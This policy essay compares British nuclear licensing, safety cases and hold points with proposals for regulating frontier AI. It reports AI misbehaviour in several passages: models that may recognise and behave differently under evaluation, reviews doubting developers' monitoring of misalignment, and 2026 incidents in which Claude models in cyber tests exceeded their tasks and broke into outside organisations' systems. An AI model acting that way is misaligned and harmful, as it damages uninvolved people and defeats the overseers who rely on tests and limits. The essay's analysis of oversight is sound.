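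In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Government would be able to block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A nuclear hold point, by contrast, lasts until the regulator is satisfied. A fixed wait is easier to enforce, but it could end before anyone has established that the model is safe.

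David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would end up serving the industry it oversees, Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could benefit if new rules raised costs for smaller rivals. Buhl and colleagues had warned that reviewing safety cases involves subjective judgements, which could allow regulators to favour some companies, though they added that companies can also lobby over the wording of rules. But a law is not bad just because a company benefits from it, and the law Amodei proposes would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

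### Parliament and the government

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its proposals for Britain in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Nor does it guarantee that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

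The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations on each. Several correspond to parts of the nuclear system. Britain has not defined which AI risks are acceptable, whereas ONR's numerical targets do this for reactors. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or have it independently verified. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found too little control over how companies train models and use them internally, and inadequate arrangements for liability.

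The MPs said that closing these gaps might require a combination of five approaches, including targeted regulation, an international convention and a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The statutory duty would be the closest to the general duty that British employers have had since 1974. Its strictness would depend on its wording. Employers have to do only what is reasonably practicable. A duty to prevent all harm would be impossible to meet with a general-purpose model.

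In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for artificial intelligence, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit, under Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good.

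Burnham told the committee that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to Byrne's transcript. This would give them access to the company similar to that of ONR's inspectors, but the proposal does not specify what they could do if they found a problem. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a British AI bill, indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill, although Burnham acknowledged that some safeguards might have to start before the summit.

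On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent evaluation of AI models before commercial release to become an established requirement. Business Quarter reported that she compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicines, and wanted it to cover models that anyone can download.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty of this kind the next day. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He worried mainly that foreign developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country, according to Constantin.

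Reynolds's objection applies most strongly to a law that tries to slow development abroad. A duty to give AISI a safety case before selling a model in Britain would be much less burdensome for a developer, particularly one that already writes safety cases for itself. Some companies might still delay a release, but nobody knows how many.

The table matches the main parts of the nuclear system with the nearest proposals for AI, as they stood in early December 2026.

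| Nuclear system | Nearest equivalent for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Site licence | Licences to develop or deploy a model (Anderljung and colleagues); licences for models, computing power and applications (ControlAI) | Proposed |
| Licence conditions | Principles enforced by a regulator (Schuett and colleagues; Ritchie and colleagues) | Proposed in Britain; EU law already requires developers to manage risks |
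| Safety case | A safety case for each model (Buhl and colleagues) | Voluntary at OpenAI; proposed as a legal requirement |
| Hold points | Reviews before staff use and before release (OpenAI); a wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Reviews voluntary; wait proposed |
| Shutdown power | A company halt system (OpenAI); government power to block training (Amodei) | Halt system voluntary; government power proposed |
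| Strict liability | Safety cases as evidence of whether a developer was negligent (Buhl and colleagues) | Proposed; no special liability law for AI in Britain |

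## Which parts of the nuclear model carry over to AI, and which do not?

The AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched has a target of 1 in 10 million a year, as strict as a reactor's. Nuclear engineers can reach figures this low with probabilistic safety analysis, but AI developers would find that much harder.

### Getting to 1 in 10 million

Suppose a reactor has a dangerous fault once every 100 years. Its main protection system, which should then shut it down, fails once in 1,000 demands. A second, independent system fails once in 100 demands.

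- Accident rate: 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million a year

Engineers can estimate the fault rate from the records of similar plants, and they can test the protection systems thousands of times. But the calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If one in ten failures of the first system also disables the second, the accident rate rises to about 1 in a million a year. Improving the second system would then hardly help, because the rate would still be 1 in a million even if that system never failed on its own.

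An AI developer could try the same calculation. Its model might refuse to help someone make a weapon, a filter might block any answer that got through, and staff might close the user's account. These safeguards are much less likely to be independent, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter, especially if both learned from similar examples.

Attackers also adapt and look for weak points, unlike failing equipment. Nuclear engineers generally leave deliberate attacks out of these risk calculations and handle them through security rules, but an AI developer can't, since misuse is one of the main dangers. If a safeguard stops 999 attempts in 1,000, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anyone who gets through can then tell others how to do it.

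Testing alone cannot show that an AI system meets a failure target of 1 in 10 million a year. At 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without a failure. Running a million copies at once would not shorten this much, because the target applies to all copies in public use combined. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

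No one can demonstrate a figure of 1 in 10 million for a model with dangerous abilities, but there are still good reasons to ask for a safety case. Defenders of AI safety cases can point out that reactor companies do not rely on testing alone either. If a developer can show that its model is unable to cause the harm in question, it does not need to know how often its safeguards fail. Some barriers also lie outside the model. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers' orders, and a trick that fools a chatbot will not necessarily fool that company.

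### What ONR accepts from software

Since designers began putting computers in reactor protection systems, British nuclear inspectors have had to judge systems they cannot fully test. Software fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, not because it wears out, and the mistake can stay hidden until an unusual set of inputs exposes it. Every copy has the same mistake, so adding more computers that run the same program doesn't protect against it.

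Sizewell B's designers planned a computer-based system to protect against all faults and a second system without computers to protect against the more likely ones, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. A minister later told MPs that inspectors would not let the operator use the software until it had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, still limits the reliability that a company can claim for any single computer-based safety system to one failure in 10,000 demands. Without a strong justification, the company should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. To demonstrate one failure in 10,000 at 99% confidence, it would need about 46,000 tests without a failure, under conditions similar to those the system will meet in use.

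Even when software tests well, ONR requires the company to show that the supplier produced it well. A team independent of the supplier must also examine the finished version, preferably using different methods. If that team finds many faults, the company must correct them, review the production process, look for similar errors elsewhere and then repeat as many of the independent checks as necessary. To meet this standard, an AI developer would have to do more than train its model to refuse each dangerous request that testers happened to find.

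ONR also tells inspectors to be wary when a company combines several weak software systems to claim a large reduction in risk. Together, the systems should normally count for no more than a tenfold reduction, unless the company justifies each one to the higher standard. Suppose an AI developer has three filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in ten. By multiplying these figures, the developer could claim that only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through all three, but under ONR's rule it could normally claim only one in ten.

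Research for ONR found that the analysts who build nuclear risk models lack guidance on which failure rates to use even for ordinary software. A reactor's protection system may also go years without having to act, whereas people try to misuse a popular AI model every day. A safeguard that failed once in 10,000 attempts would therefore fail often.

ONR's two forms of evidence, good production and independent checks, carry over well to AI, as does its caution about numbers. Its approach to backup systems is harder to copy. When a vital function needs two different safety systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other to work without a computer. Many of the harms people fear from AI happen through computers, and there is no obvious equivalent of a separate electrical circuit that shuts everything down.

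### AI inside nuclear plants

ONR has also begun to consider AI on the sites it regulates. In April 2024, it reported that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI for critical safety or security functions (ONR, 2024). The more safety depends on an AI system, the more fully ONR expects the company to explain it. If conventional equipment can control the risk, the company need only show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm.

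Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR tested its approach in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies and regulators discuss a proposed technology without making a formal decision. Participants considered AI that looks for defects in radiographs of welds and AI that sorts nuclear waste. For each use, they outlined a mock assurance case with three claims: that the company has defined what the system must do, that the system does it at first, and that it will keep doing it.

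ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with the existing rules. It also concluded that goal-setting regulation can accommodate AI better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up with new technology. ONR was judging its own style of regulation, in a project meant to speed up the use of AI, and said the findings were not a formal regulatory position.

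The systems were also much simpler than a frontier model. Each did one task, learned from examples that people had labelled, and stopped learning before use. A company can define what counts as a defective weld, although real defects are so rare that it may struggle to find enough training examples. Nobody can specify the right response to everything people might ask a general-purpose model, so a developer would have trouble making the first of the three claims.

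*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, found that both of ONR's forms of evidence are hard to obtain for AI. Developers have not settled on good practice, and any standard may soon go out of date. Independent checkers usually cannot trace a model's behaviour back to a design decision, so they have to test it from the outside. Because similar inputs can produce very different outputs, a good result on one test is weak evidence that the model will do well on the next. The report concluded that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and that the obstacles are close to insurmountable for all but the simplest uses.

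Adelard recommends that companies using AI on nuclear sites examine the whole system around it, including the people who supervise it, and does not call for a ban. A company might show that the AI's failures are harmless, that other equipment will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes a larger risk than it creates. For example, it could keep a robot in an enclosed space where nothing the robot does can cause an accident. A second report for ONR, which Adelard calls a route map, sets out the research needed before companies can go further.

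This approach would be most useful for frontier AI if the safety case relied less on the model's good behaviour and more on the limits around it. A developer could restrict which computers the model can reach, require a person to approve serious actions and make sure staff can stop it. The difficulty is commercial as well as technical, because customers pay for models that can do many kinds of work with little supervision, and each new permission removes one of the limits the safety case depends on.

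### Who checks the developer's argument?

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, already looks somewhat like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) has eight main claims, with supporting arguments and a list of limitations. It also includes a review by Anthropic's model, Claude.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gives less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

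They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

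METR has raised similar doubts about Anthropic's other main argument, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence in the February 2026 edition did not adequately support this conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

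These reviews show that outsiders can find real weaknesses in a developer's argument, even when they accept its conclusion. The terms of the reviews were less reassuring. In October, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

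Anthropic's reason is fair, and nuclear companies also keep commercial and security details from the public. A regulator can reach a sound decision using evidence it does not publish. The bigger difference is that a nuclear regulator can act on a bad review. In March 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found 12 of its 15 assessments of Sizewell B's third periodic safety review satisfactory, but also found that the operator had not re-examined parts of its safety case thoroughly enough. The operator needs a licence, and ONR can enforce the licence conditions. METR can publish its criticism if Anthropic allows it, but cannot stop the company from using a model.

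### Models that cross borders

ONR's power to order a shutdown has no equivalent in AI once a thief has copied a model's weights or the developer has published them for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They are a computer file, so they don't stay in one place as a reactor does, and nobody can find and delete every copy.

A regulator could require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The requirements would have to be stricter than for a model that stays on the company's computers, because other people can train a published model further and remove its safeguards. Asking for a new safety case after publication would also achieve little, so the first one would have to hold for as long as anyone might use the model.

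Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, which limits what a British licence could do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain could license access to its market, as it does with medicines made abroad, and require a safety case before a developer sells a model to British customers. This would protect those customers reasonably well. It would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack Britain, or a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it for itself.

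British nuclear licensing also does not cover reactors abroad. British inspectors could not have prevented the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, but its fallout led to restrictions on some sheep farms in Wales and Cumbria until 2012. Unlike fallout, however, a cyberattack does not weaken with distance.

Another answer is to treat data centres as the sites. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and a government can switch off. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes proposals to control chips much as governments control nuclear material, relying on the small number of companies that supply the chips. The main weaknesses Hatz reports are that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that controls on them may fail once someone releases a trained model, a problem with no direct nuclear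 parallel.

If Britain licensed data centres, the licences would mostly cover work done in Britain, and they could push developers to train elsewhere. The parts of a nuclear licence that concern the company are easier to transfer. A regulator could check that a developer has enough competent staff, that someone in its British business has real authority over safety, and that its security is good enough to protect the model's weights.

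### Hold points for something that changes in months

Regulators could not apply a process that takes years or produces tens of thousands of pages to every new AI model, because developers can replace their best models within months. Sizewell B, by contrast, opened in 1995 and has had three periodic safety reviews. Anthropic's report covered its models up to 15 July, and METR published its October review more than three months after that date.

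When engineers change one part of a conventional program, they can often show that the rest will behave as before. Adelard warns that retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the update, so the company has to retest much more of it. ONR was more flexible in the sandbox report, saying that not every change needs complete revalidation and that companies should assess each change's likely effects. That is workable for a system that reads radiographs, but with a general-purpose model, the company may not know which changes are minor until it has run the tests.

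Hold points help because they depend on what a company is about to do rather than on the date. A developer could need permission before a very large training run, before its staff use the model and before release. The hold point before training would be the weakest, because there would be no model to test. A nuclear company also seeks permission to build before it has a reactor, but its engineers can predict how the design will behave far better than AI researchers can predict what a training run will produce. The safety case for this first hold point would have to concentrate on security, how the company will contain the model and which results would make it stop.

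Incidents in 2026 showed why requiring permission only at release is too late. AISI tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is.

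In four other cases, Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during tests for Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed some of the relevant tests, and the company found the fourth case only later. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

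Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and patterns across the industry.

These incidents strengthen the case for early hold points but also complicate it, because a regulator would want test results before giving permission, and the tests themselves can cause harm. The nuclear hold points before fuel delivery and first criticality are a sensible precedent, because testing a reactor also creates danger. An AI regulator could require proof of containment before anyone tests a powerful model without its safeguards. It would have to apply the same rule to AISI to be credible.

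The law would also have to settle who was responsible. An outside company built the tests in Anthropic's four cases. The nuclear rule that makes licensees responsible for their suppliers' mistakes could apply to AI developers with little change.

### What other researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and its history. The works cover early nuclear research, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with many uses, that it advances much faster, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.

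Hatz accepts these differences but finds that a comparison can be useful even if the two fields are not closely similar. It can give researchers concepts to work with, warn them about approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, asking why the site licence does not fit AI brings up the problems of copied weights and foreign developers.

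The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic. They recommend a regulator with deep technical expertise, oversight from development to use, and systems for reporting accidents and near misses. Most of those that study regulators' powers focus on American agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Researchers have written much less about Britain's combination of broad goals, a duty to keep reducing risk, and a licence that makes one company responsible.
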